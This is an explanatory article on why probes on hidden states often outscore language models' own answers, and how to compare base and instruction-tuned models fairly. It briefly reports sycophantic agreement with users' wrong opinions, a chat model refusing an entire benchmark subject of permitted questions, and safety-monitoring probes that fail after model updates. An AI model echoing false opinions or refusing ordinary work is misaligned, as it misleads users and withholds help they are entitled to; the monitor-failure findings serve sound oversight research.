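# Probe accuracy and answer accuracy in base and instruction-tuned language models

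## What is being compared, and why compare base and instruction-tuned models?

Answer accuracy is the share of questions that a language model answers correctly. Probe accuracy is the share that a small classifier, called a probe, gets right when given only the numbers the model computed internally. The probe often does better, and the difference between the two scores is called the probe-answer gap. Many open models have both a base version, trained to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which the developer made by training the base model further to act as an assistant. Researchers can measure the gap in both versions to find out whether it appeared during the further training or existed before.

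The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" illustrates such a gap. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on this question. The model placed 76% of its probability on "BMW" and about 1% on "Volvo", and "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 sampled answers. A probe on the same model's internal numbers scored six candidate answers and ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, above all four wrong answers. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a yes-or-no verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected the right answer.

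### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The model produces its next word from only one of these, the hidden state of the last token after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Information at an earlier token or in a middle layer affects the answer only if later computation carries it to that last position in a usable form, so the hidden states can contain information that the answer doesn't reflect.

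Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic method: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The model itself stays fixed and only the classifier learns. A linear probe is the plainest version. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the probe's estimate that, for example, a statement is true. The idea goes back to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, and it has since left the laboratory: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes that Google built for its own commercial models.

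Gekhman and colleagues wanted a probe that could tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If they had simply collected the model's correct and incorrect answers, the correct ones would have come mostly from familiar questions and the incorrect ones from unfamiliar questions, and the probe might have learned to detect familiarity rather than correctness. So they used 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they took the correct answer as the positive example, then sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes the output more random) until the model gave a wrong answer as the negative example. They removed training questions that overlapped with the test set, trained one probe per layer, and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of questions.

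A probe is separate from the model it examines. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, stress that a successful probe shows only that a classifier can recover the information. It does not show that the model's output scores lack that information, or why the model chose the wrong answer.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model processes trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main pretraining run for its base models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger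 model, all base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, but switches the material to pairs of prompts and good responses, so that the model picks up the habit of answering.
- Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices, and then push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers directly.
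- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts a program in the reward model's place, for instance a unit test for code or an exact-match check on a sum.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model was trained on, defines the stages in much the same way. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says more briefly that the first stage teaches form, the second taste and the third judgment.

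The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the names suggest. Before any post-training, Olmo 3 goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in it. A recent base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

### The claim that models know more than they say

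Several groups had hinted at such a gap, among them Orgad and colleagues in 2024. Gekhman and colleagues gave it a definition that someone can compute. They start from a question, a set of plausible answers and any method of scoring those answers. Knowledge, for that question and that scoring method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the incorrect one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

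In the Volvo case, two correct and four incorrect candidates made eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ordered three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ordered all eight correctly, so K was 1. External knowledge is K under a score that uses only the model's output probabilities, while internal knowledge is K under a score that may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge when K under some internal score is clearly higher than K under every external score.

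To test this, they took about 1,700 questions per model on four kinds of fact: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one by hand if it was missing, and had another language model mark the answers. The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The probe beat the best of the three in all twelve combinations of model and kind of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score ordered half the pairs correctly, the probe would order about 70% correctly. The gap varied widely by model, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The probe also had a slight advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the output scores did not.

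In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. The figure was still 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but adding the missing correct answers to the pool raised it to 32.0%, so the missing answers are the main limit on improving a model this way.

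Newer and larger models have a similar problem. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the tested facts but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives reason to doubt how hidden this information is. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 (the chance that it scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing). But the model's answer margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, already reached an AUROC of 0.89 without any trained classifier. Every margin was above zero, and moving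 the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to 0.008.

A badly placed cut-off can therefore look like hidden knowledge when probe accuracy is compared only with answer accuracy. It does not explain the 40%, however, because K depends only on how the answers to one question are ranked, so a constant bias towards one reply cannot lower it. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with output scores from the start.

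*Inside-Out* tested only instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct), sensibly enough, because these are the models people use. But the result cannot show whether post-training caused the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, because nobody measured the same three models before post-training. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found that probes were more accurate than answers in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it has the same limitation. In that paper, "base model" means the instruction-tuned model before the researchers' own edits.

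### What a matched pair adds

There are good reasons to expect either answer. Post-training rewards text that people like and doesn't directly supervise the hidden states, so it could pull the answers away from what the model computes internally. Villuri and colleagues describe this suspicion before testing it. Laubrock instead starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. If so, the hidden states should stay much the same while the answers change, and may well improve.

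A matched pair consists of a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it. The two share an architecture, and the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so post-training accounts for the differences between them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares such pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their Instruct versions. It examines hidden states as well as outputs because most earlier research on post-training had judged it by outputs alone. Comparing the two models can also show that a mechanism that seems to come from post-training was largely present before it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a mechanism in instruction-tuned models that leads them to echo a user's wrong opinion. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already had most of the same components, and post-training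 had strengthened some of them.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version reveals little about which stage of post-training caused their differences. Meta's recipe for Llama combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on answer formats, and Meta does not release the checkpoints in between. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) therefore attributes its base-instruct differences to post-training as a whole. Du and colleagues add a Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, but it comes from a separate project with its own data, so it is not an intermediate checkpoint of Meta's Instruct model. Olmo 3 is more useful because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

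The gap is a difference, and so its change has two parts:

change in gap = (change in probe accuracy) − (change in answer accuracy)

The gap between probe and answer accuracy can narrow because the answers improved or because the probe got worse, and it can stay the same while both decline. Laubrock found both declining in OLMo 3 on true and false statements about assorted facts. He measured both with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a score better separates true statements from false ones. Between the base and final models, d′ fell from 1.89 to 1.64 for the probe and from 1.61 to 1.34 for the answers, so the gap barely changed.

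With that in mind, a matched comparison that finds a gap at all can come out in five ways, and each matters to people who study honesty in AI systems:

- The gap is about equally large in both models, in which case work on honest assistants has to reckon with something that assistant training did not bring in.
- The gap is wider after post-training, so that asking the assistant is a poorer guide to its internal information than asking its base model.
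- The gap is narrower after post-training, which would mean that ordinary training already does part of the job for which researchers want probes.
- The gap exists only before post-training, and then a striking result on a base model is no evidence about the assistant that people talk to.
- The gap exists only after post-training, the most troubling case, since the base model's answers used information that the assistant's answers leave out.

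Laubrock tested six matched model families and found that the direction of change depended on the task. When asked whether a German text came from a person or an AI, the models on average separated the two less well in their answers after post-training, although probes could still tell them apart. On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the answers improved instead. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, while the model's answers tended to rank the false ones higher. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were at ceiling too. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already judged these statements perfectly, so post-training had no gap to close.

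## How can the gap be measured the same way in both models?

The change in the gap depends on probe accuracy and answer accuracy in each model. If a researcher raises only one of these, for example by giving one probe more training examples, the result will look like an effect of post-training. Answer accuracy is fairly easy to keep comparable, although the prompt can change it a good deal. Probe accuracy is harder to keep comparable, partly because researchers use "probe" for classifiers that perform quite different tasks.

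### Truth probes, error probes and choice probes

A truth probe classifies a finished statement, or a question with an answer attached, as correct or incorrect. The probe in *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, is typical. Like the probe of Gekhman and colleagues, it was trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

An error probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trains such probes on hidden states from early in the model's reasoning, before it has settled on an answer.

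A choice probe picks one option from a list of candidates. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* uses a classifier with one output per option, trained to predict the correct option from the hidden state at the last token before the answer.

Only a choice probe's accuracy can be compared directly with answer accuracy, because the probe and the model choose among the same options for the same questions, and random guessing would give both the same score. If a truth probe gets 80% of true-or-false statements right and a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, the difference between their scores means little, because guessing would score 50% on the first task and 25% on the second.

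A truth probe can serve as a choice probe if the researcher scores every candidate answer with it and picks the highest-scoring one, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their sampled answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead trains truth probes on single factual statements, applies one to answers sampled from a model, and keeps the answers that score above 0.5. The probe kept about 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. This is a useful filter, but the 64% is not comparable with the model's answer accuracy because it excludes the discarded answers.

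The scoring rule also has to be the same for both models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes with a model's own probabilities on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. When the probe labeled each sentence separately against a fixed cut-off, it generally did worse than choosing the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. When the probe also compared the two sentences, it did better on some sets of pairs and worse on others. A researcher who used the fixed cut-off for one model and the pairwise rule for the other could therefore find a gap that came only from the scoring.

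Error probes are also hard to compare across a matched pair because their labels depend on the model. Suppose the base model answers 60% of questions correctly and the tuned model 80%. An error probe that always predicts "right" then scores 60% on the base model and 80% on the tuned model, without using the hidden states at all. Also, when a question has four options, correctly predicting that the model's answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one.

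An error probe can also succeed just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection* therefore separates comparisons across questions from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where recognising difficulty cannot help. Villuri and colleagues found a related shortcut in models' written conclusions, where ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes.

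### From hidden state to output scores to answer

The model computes scores from its hidden state and then uses them to choose an answer, and a gap can arise at either step. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe this with four quantities. Z is the correct answer. R is the hidden state of the last token after the final layer. S is the list of scores the model computes from R, one for each candidate answer. The fourth is the chosen answer, which is the candidate with the highest score.

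They measure information with conditional entropy. H(Z|X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who has seen X. For a choice between two equally likely options, it runs from 0 bits, when X settles the question, to 1 bit, when X is no help. Then

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|answer)

The inequality holds because the model computes S from R and picks the answer from S. Each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any. Comparing a probe with the chosen answer covers both steps at once, so it does not show which step lost the information.

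Their counterexample shows that a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy can be misleading. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state be Z. The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2, so the scores are 0 and −2 when Z is 0, and 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model always picks option 0 and is right half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is always right. But the hidden state holds no information about the answer that the scores lack, because the second score also identifies Z. The remaining uncertainty about Z is 0 bits given either the hidden state, H(Z|R), or the scores, H(Z|S). It is 1 bit given the model's answer, H(Z|answer), because picking the highest score discards all the information about Z.

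We can find out which step lost the information by training a second classifier on S, using the same questions, and comparing it with the probe on R. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on two checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. On the questions that the later checkpoint got wrong, they detected no advantage for the hidden state. On the earlier checkpoint's errors, the classifier trained on scores did much better than the one trained on hidden states, which the inequality rules out for ideal classifiers. These classifiers were not ideal, since they had only 20 training examples per candidate answer, and 25 scores are probably easier to learn from than an entire hidden state. A tie, or a small lead for either classifier, is therefore weak evidence.

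In the inequality, S has to mean the scores of the candidate answers, because the scores for the model's whole vocabulary are usually enough to reconstruct R. R has to be the last token's final state. Many probes use a middle layer instead, where the inequality gives no guarantee because later layers can still bring in information from other tokens.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured all three levels on the same 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, such as "John promised Mary to leave". Each measurement chose between the same two names for the person who leaves. For the answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two names. For the middle level, they applied the model's own output matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into scores, to the hidden states at every layer. This needs no training, but the matrix is built for the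 final layer, so a poor result at a middle layer may only mean that the matrix does not fit there. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 59% from its answers, 71% from the best layer under the output matrix and 94% from the best probe.

### Three ways for an answer to fail

Villuri and colleagues use the same idea as a diagnostic for yes-or-no questions. When a model's answers are no better than guessing, they also look at the AUROC of the answer margin and the AUROC of a probe.

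| What has gone wrong | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision threshold has shifted | high | high | one fitted cut-off, or a prompt that moves the margins |
| The verdict never reaches the output | high | about 0.5 | only a method that uses the hidden states |
| There is no verdict | low | low | nothing |

The margin is m = u · h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the output weights for YES and for NO. If the model can reply only YES or NO, it replies YES whenever m is above zero. If the threshold is shifted, m is higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones but has the same sign for nearly all of them. In Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to everything, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the verdict does not affect the output, valid and invalid conclusions differ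 in their hidden states, but in a direction that does not change m.

Real models fall between these cases. Most of Qwen3-0.6B's problem came from the threshold, and a smaller part came from information missing from the margin. Villuri and colleagues saw a different failure when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. The AUROC was far below 0.5, meaning the scores ranked the options backwards, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

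"No verdict" needs the most caution because it rests on a probe that found nothing. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may fail because it was trained badly, not because the information is absent. Conversely, a successful probe does not show that the model has reached a decision.

A base model and its tuned version can show the same gap for different reasons. The base model might score 60% against a probe's 90% because its threshold for choosing an answer is off, while the tuned model might show the same 30-point gap because its internal judgment no longer reaches the output. Someone who measured only probe and answer accuracy would conclude that post-training had changed nothing. When there are more than two options, a constant preference for some options has the same effect as a shifted threshold, and fitting one constant per option corrects it.

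### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher can train a new probe on each model to measure how much a classifier can extract from that model's hidden states. These are called refitted probes. Another option is to train one probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned model. This frozen probe measures whether what it learned from the base model still works on the tuned one.

Ravulapalli and Chadha used both a frozen probe and a refitted probe while following a version of Olmo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the refitted probe's fell only to 79.2%, so using the frozen probe alone would have made the loss look about twice as large. They add that the difference between the two does not divide neatly into information that moved and information that disappeared.

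Other researchers have found the same thing with probes for safety monitoring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for such things as harmful requests and personal data, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on to the weights. About 43% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of what had been lost, so the information had mostly survived. (Duan's "base model" is an instruction-tuned model before the update, so these are not matched pairs in the sense used here.)

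*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses four matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and shows that a frozen probe can also miss an improvement. Its probes separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the instruction-tuned model changed its AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.027. Probes trained on the tuned models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the base models' own probes and beat the frozen probe in all four pairs.

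A frozen probe can also rank prompts about as well as before after its cut-off has stopped working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated releases. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons. So a frozen probe's accuracy can drop just because all its scores have moved up or down.

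The gap should therefore be measured with refitted probes, with the frozen probe as an extra measurement. If the refitted probe holds up and the frozen one falls, a classifier can still extract the information but needs different weights to do so. Refitted probes are only comparable if they get the same training questions and the same number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) makes this comparison carefully. It plots the error of truth probes on OLMo-3 against the number of training labels, with separate curves for the base model and each stage of post-training, so its conclusion does not depend on one arbitrary training-set size.

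### Choosing the layer and checking the probe

A probe's accuracy depends on the layer it uses, and researchers usually train one probe per layer and report the best. This inflates the result if they pick the layer using the same questions that produce the final score. Lu and colleagues reported the best result across five token combinations and all layers, which for the 40-layer Qwen3-14B means about 200 probes on 48 sentences. If 200 independent probes guessed at random, the best would typically get 33 or 34 of the 48 right, or about 70%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

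Luck inflates a weak probe's score more than the score of one already near 100%, so subtracting one model's result from the other's does not cancel the inflation. The best probe on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B scored 60%, which could be due to luck alone.

The remedy is to choose the layer using questions outside the test set, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and to choose it separately for each model. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer within the training data in each of 30 rounds and got layer 18 every time. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out one of their older plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

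Even with a properly chosen layer, a probe may use a shortcut. The standard check is a control task, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains an identical probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the control probe's accuracy on the random ones. If the control probe does nearly as well as the real one, the real probe's accuracy reflects the probe's ability to fit labels more than what the model represents.

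The random labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test questions. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each four-option question its own random letter. No probe can predict these letters for questions outside the training set, so the control mostly reproduces the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a tougher control. The paper's probes predict whether the model will succeed from a given point in its reasoning, but they might only learn how far along that point is. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position remains informative. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

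Lu and colleagues held out whole groups of items to test for a different shortcut. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one to leave, while in "John told Mary to leave", it is Mary, so a probe might learn which verb goes with which answer and nothing about the sentence. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type used the same verb. When the researchers tested the probe on a verb left out of its training, Qwen3-14B still did well, but accuracy on these sentences fell by 30 points or more in the six smaller models, which include every base model in the main comparison. The probe scores for those models therefore depend a good deal on memorised verbs.

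### Scoring only the model's errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha report a probe's accuracy on only the questions that the model got wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) does the same, and its probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the trials where the model had named a wrong one. For a single model, this is decent evidence that the hidden states contain information that the answer does not reflect.

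Scoring a probe only on the questions each model gets wrong compares the two models on different questions. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B on 400 questions, the base model got 194 wrong, and after supervised fine-tuning it got 58 wrong. The probe scores on these two sets don't measure the same thing, and the 58 questions are probably harder. The wrong answers can also reveal the right ones. If a model answers YES to everything, all its errors are questions whose correct answer is NO, so a fake probe that always outputs NO scores 100% on them.

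It is better to test on all the questions and count four outcomes: both right, only the probe right, only the answer right, and both wrong. The gap is then

gap = (share where only the probe is right) − (share where only the answer is right)

and a small gap may be the difference between two sizeable numbers. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* found that the probe on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was only 0.2 points more accurate than the model's answers. Yet the two picked the same option only 89.7% of the time.

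If a researcher records the outcome of each question for both models, they can also compare the models fairly on the questions both got wrong, and look at the questions that moved from one group to another. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not do this for their error groups because they had not saved which questions were in each group.

### Points of gap and share expressed

The size of a gap in percentage points can be misleading even when the rest of the measurement is right. In an invented example with two-option questions, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

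| Invented example | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| Gap | 30 points | 28 points |
| Probe accuracy above chance | 40 points | 30 points |
| Answer accuracy above chance | 10 points | 2 points |
| Share expressed | 25% | about 7% |

The gap narrowed by two points, which sounds like a slight improvement, but the tuned model's answers are barely better than coin flips. The last row captures this. It is

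share expressed = (answer accuracy − chance) ÷ (probe accuracy − chance)

where chance is 50% for two options, 25% for four, and so on. The base model's answers show a quarter of the above-chance knowledge that the probe can extract, and the tuned model's answers show about a fifteenth.

The gap in points measures how many more questions the probe gets right than the model does, while the share expressed measures how much of the readable information shows up in the answers, so neither number replaces the other. The share becomes erratic when the probe is close to chance, and it can exceed 100% if the answers are more accurate than the probe. Estimating it precisely also takes many questions. With 1,000 questions in the invented example, the uncertainty in answer accuracy alone would give a range of about −4% to 17% for the tuned model's share and 17% to 33% for the base model's.

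In real results too, the gap can narrow while the share expressed either falls or rises. For Qwen3-0.6B, Lu and colleagues report a gap of 34 points in the base model and 32 in the instruction-tuned one. Their ratio of answer accuracy to probe accuracy, which doesn't subtract chance, also hardly changes, from 63% to 61%. After correcting for chance, the share expressed falls from 21% to 3%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap narrows from 25 points to 4 and the share expressed rises from 45% to 83%, because answer accuracy stayed the same while probe accuracy fell. These comparisons are illustrations more than findings, since they rest on only 48 sentences and Lu and colleagues estimate that the individual accuracies have 95% intervals between 23 and 42 points wide.

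### What every comparison should report

For the base model and the tuned model alike, on identical questions with identical options, a comparison should give:

- answer accuracy next to the chance level, and answer accuracy again after fitting one cut-off, or one constant per option, on other questions
- the AUROC of the answer margin, which shows how well the output scores rank the options before any threshold applies
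- the accuracy of a refitted choice probe, with its layer chosen on separate questions and the same number of training labels for both models, next to the score of a control probe
- the accuracy of the base model's probe when applied unchanged to the tuned model
- the four counts of who was right, with a record for each question
- the gap in points and the share expressed, both with uncertainty intervals

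The intervals should come from resampling groups of related questions, as Villuri and colleagues did, because twenty versions of one logic puzzle are not independent tests. Computing the same figures for each intermediate checkpoint can show where a change began. Laubrock followed OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus stage by stage. One branch of OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

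## How much of a difference can the answer format explain?

A base model and its tuned version normally receive the same questions in different forms. The base model gets plain text to continue, such as a question followed by "Answer:". The tuned model gets the question inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and writes a reply. A difference in their scores may therefore come from the weights, the template, or how the researcher turns a reply into an answer. The template may also affect probe accuracy, because the model computes its hidden states from the whole input, including the markup.

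### How the format changes the answer score

Researchers usually score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. This suits a base model, because the text after "Answer:" is very likely to be a letter. An instruction-tuned model may start with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", in which case the researcher is comparing the probabilities of four letters at a point where the model would not write a letter.

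*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this first-token choice differed from the choice in the written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by reply. For the 70B version, they differed on 13.2%. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 scored 51.2% by first token and 52.0% by reply, yet the two choices differed on 15.1% of the questions. So the number of questions that only the probe gets right may depend on the scoring method even when the gap between probe and answer accuracy barely changes.

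An opening phrase also affects the probe. A probe on the last token of the prompt uses the hidden state just before the answer letter in the base model, but just before "Sure" in the tuned one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that counting back a fixed number of tokens doesn't help, because templates differ in length and Llama's assistant header alone takes up several tokens. Choosing the token by its role, such as the last token of the question, is safer.

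Refusals also lower the answer score. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its safety training. The model gets no credit for these questions when its replies are scored, but first-token scoring still assigns it a choice on each one.

Other replies contain no answer that a program can find. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a one-word YES or NO on 1,200 conclusions, and 113 replies contained neither word. Accuracy was 84.8% with those replies counted as wrong, 93.7% without them, and 94.3% when the researchers instead compared the model's scores for YES and NO. According to *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), base models do not produce the marker that ends a turn, so their text runs on to the length limit and parsed replies are not comparable across a matched pair.

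The rule used to extract answers can change measured accuracy even when every reply contains an answer. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, examined a suite of financial tests whose code goes down a list of labels and returns the first one that occurs anywhere in the reply. The general evaluation program on which that code is based instead returns the label that occurs earliest in the reply. If the list is "negative, positive" and the reply is "positive rather than negative", the first rule records "negative" and the second records "positive". On identical replies, the two rules gave accuracies up to 42 points apart. On one dataset, four of seven models did worse than always guessing the most common label under one rule, but better under the other. Some replies only repeated the question ("whether the price will rise or fall") and still received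 a score. With the chat template added, the choice of rule could still change the score in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task.

Worked examples in the prompt can make the largest difference. Researchers often give them to a base model, to show it what kind of answer to produce, but not to the tuned one. Villuri and colleagues tested their effect on the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to everything. Four examples raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%, mostly by moving the cut-off between YES and NO, since the AUROC of the answer margin rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. A probe on the same model, without examples, was 90% accurate. If the examples left the probe's accuracy unchanged, they would shrink the gap between probe and answer accuracy from 40 points to about 8 with no change in the weights.

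Examples can also distort answers. Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B Chat a made-up question with "Answer: C" under it before asking it about public opinion. Judging by the first token of its response, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was told to start with a letter.

### Tuning and template measured separately

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the weights from that of the template by comparing three conditions: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on four-option MMLU questions. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and they compared the probabilities of the four letters. In the template condition,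 they put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, so the model could not begin with an opening phrase.

They measured calibration as well as accuracy. Expected calibration error uses the probability of each option as the model's confidence in it. The options are sorted into ten bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its options that are correct, with fuller bins given more weight. An error of zero means perfect calibration. If options with an average confidence of 75% are right 60% of the time, that bin is off by 15 points.

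| Model | Accuracy (%): base | tuned, plain | tuned, template | Calibration error (points): base | tuned, plain | tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
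| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

On average, the tuned weights raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The template raised them by a further 1.1 and 2.7 points, respectively. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template makes it somewhat worse.

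The averages fit some models better than others. Gemma 3 4B, whose calibration error rose by 32 points from tuning alone, accounts for a good part of the 13.1-point average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the template added almost as much calibration error as tuning did (4.9 points against 5.1), and in the 70B version it added more. The template also accounted for 3.2 of the 5.3 points of accuracy that Qwen3 4B gained.

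The template's figure of 2.7 points also reflects a small change in wording, from "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to an instruction to answer. It is probably a low estimate of the format's effect in ordinary chat use, because the prompt left no room for an opening phrase or a refusal.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares prompts with and without the template on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in both conditions. The template lowered accuracy in all six models, usually by a substantial amount.

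Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on where the answer appears in the template. They placed each of a question's four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct in three ways: the probability of replying "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

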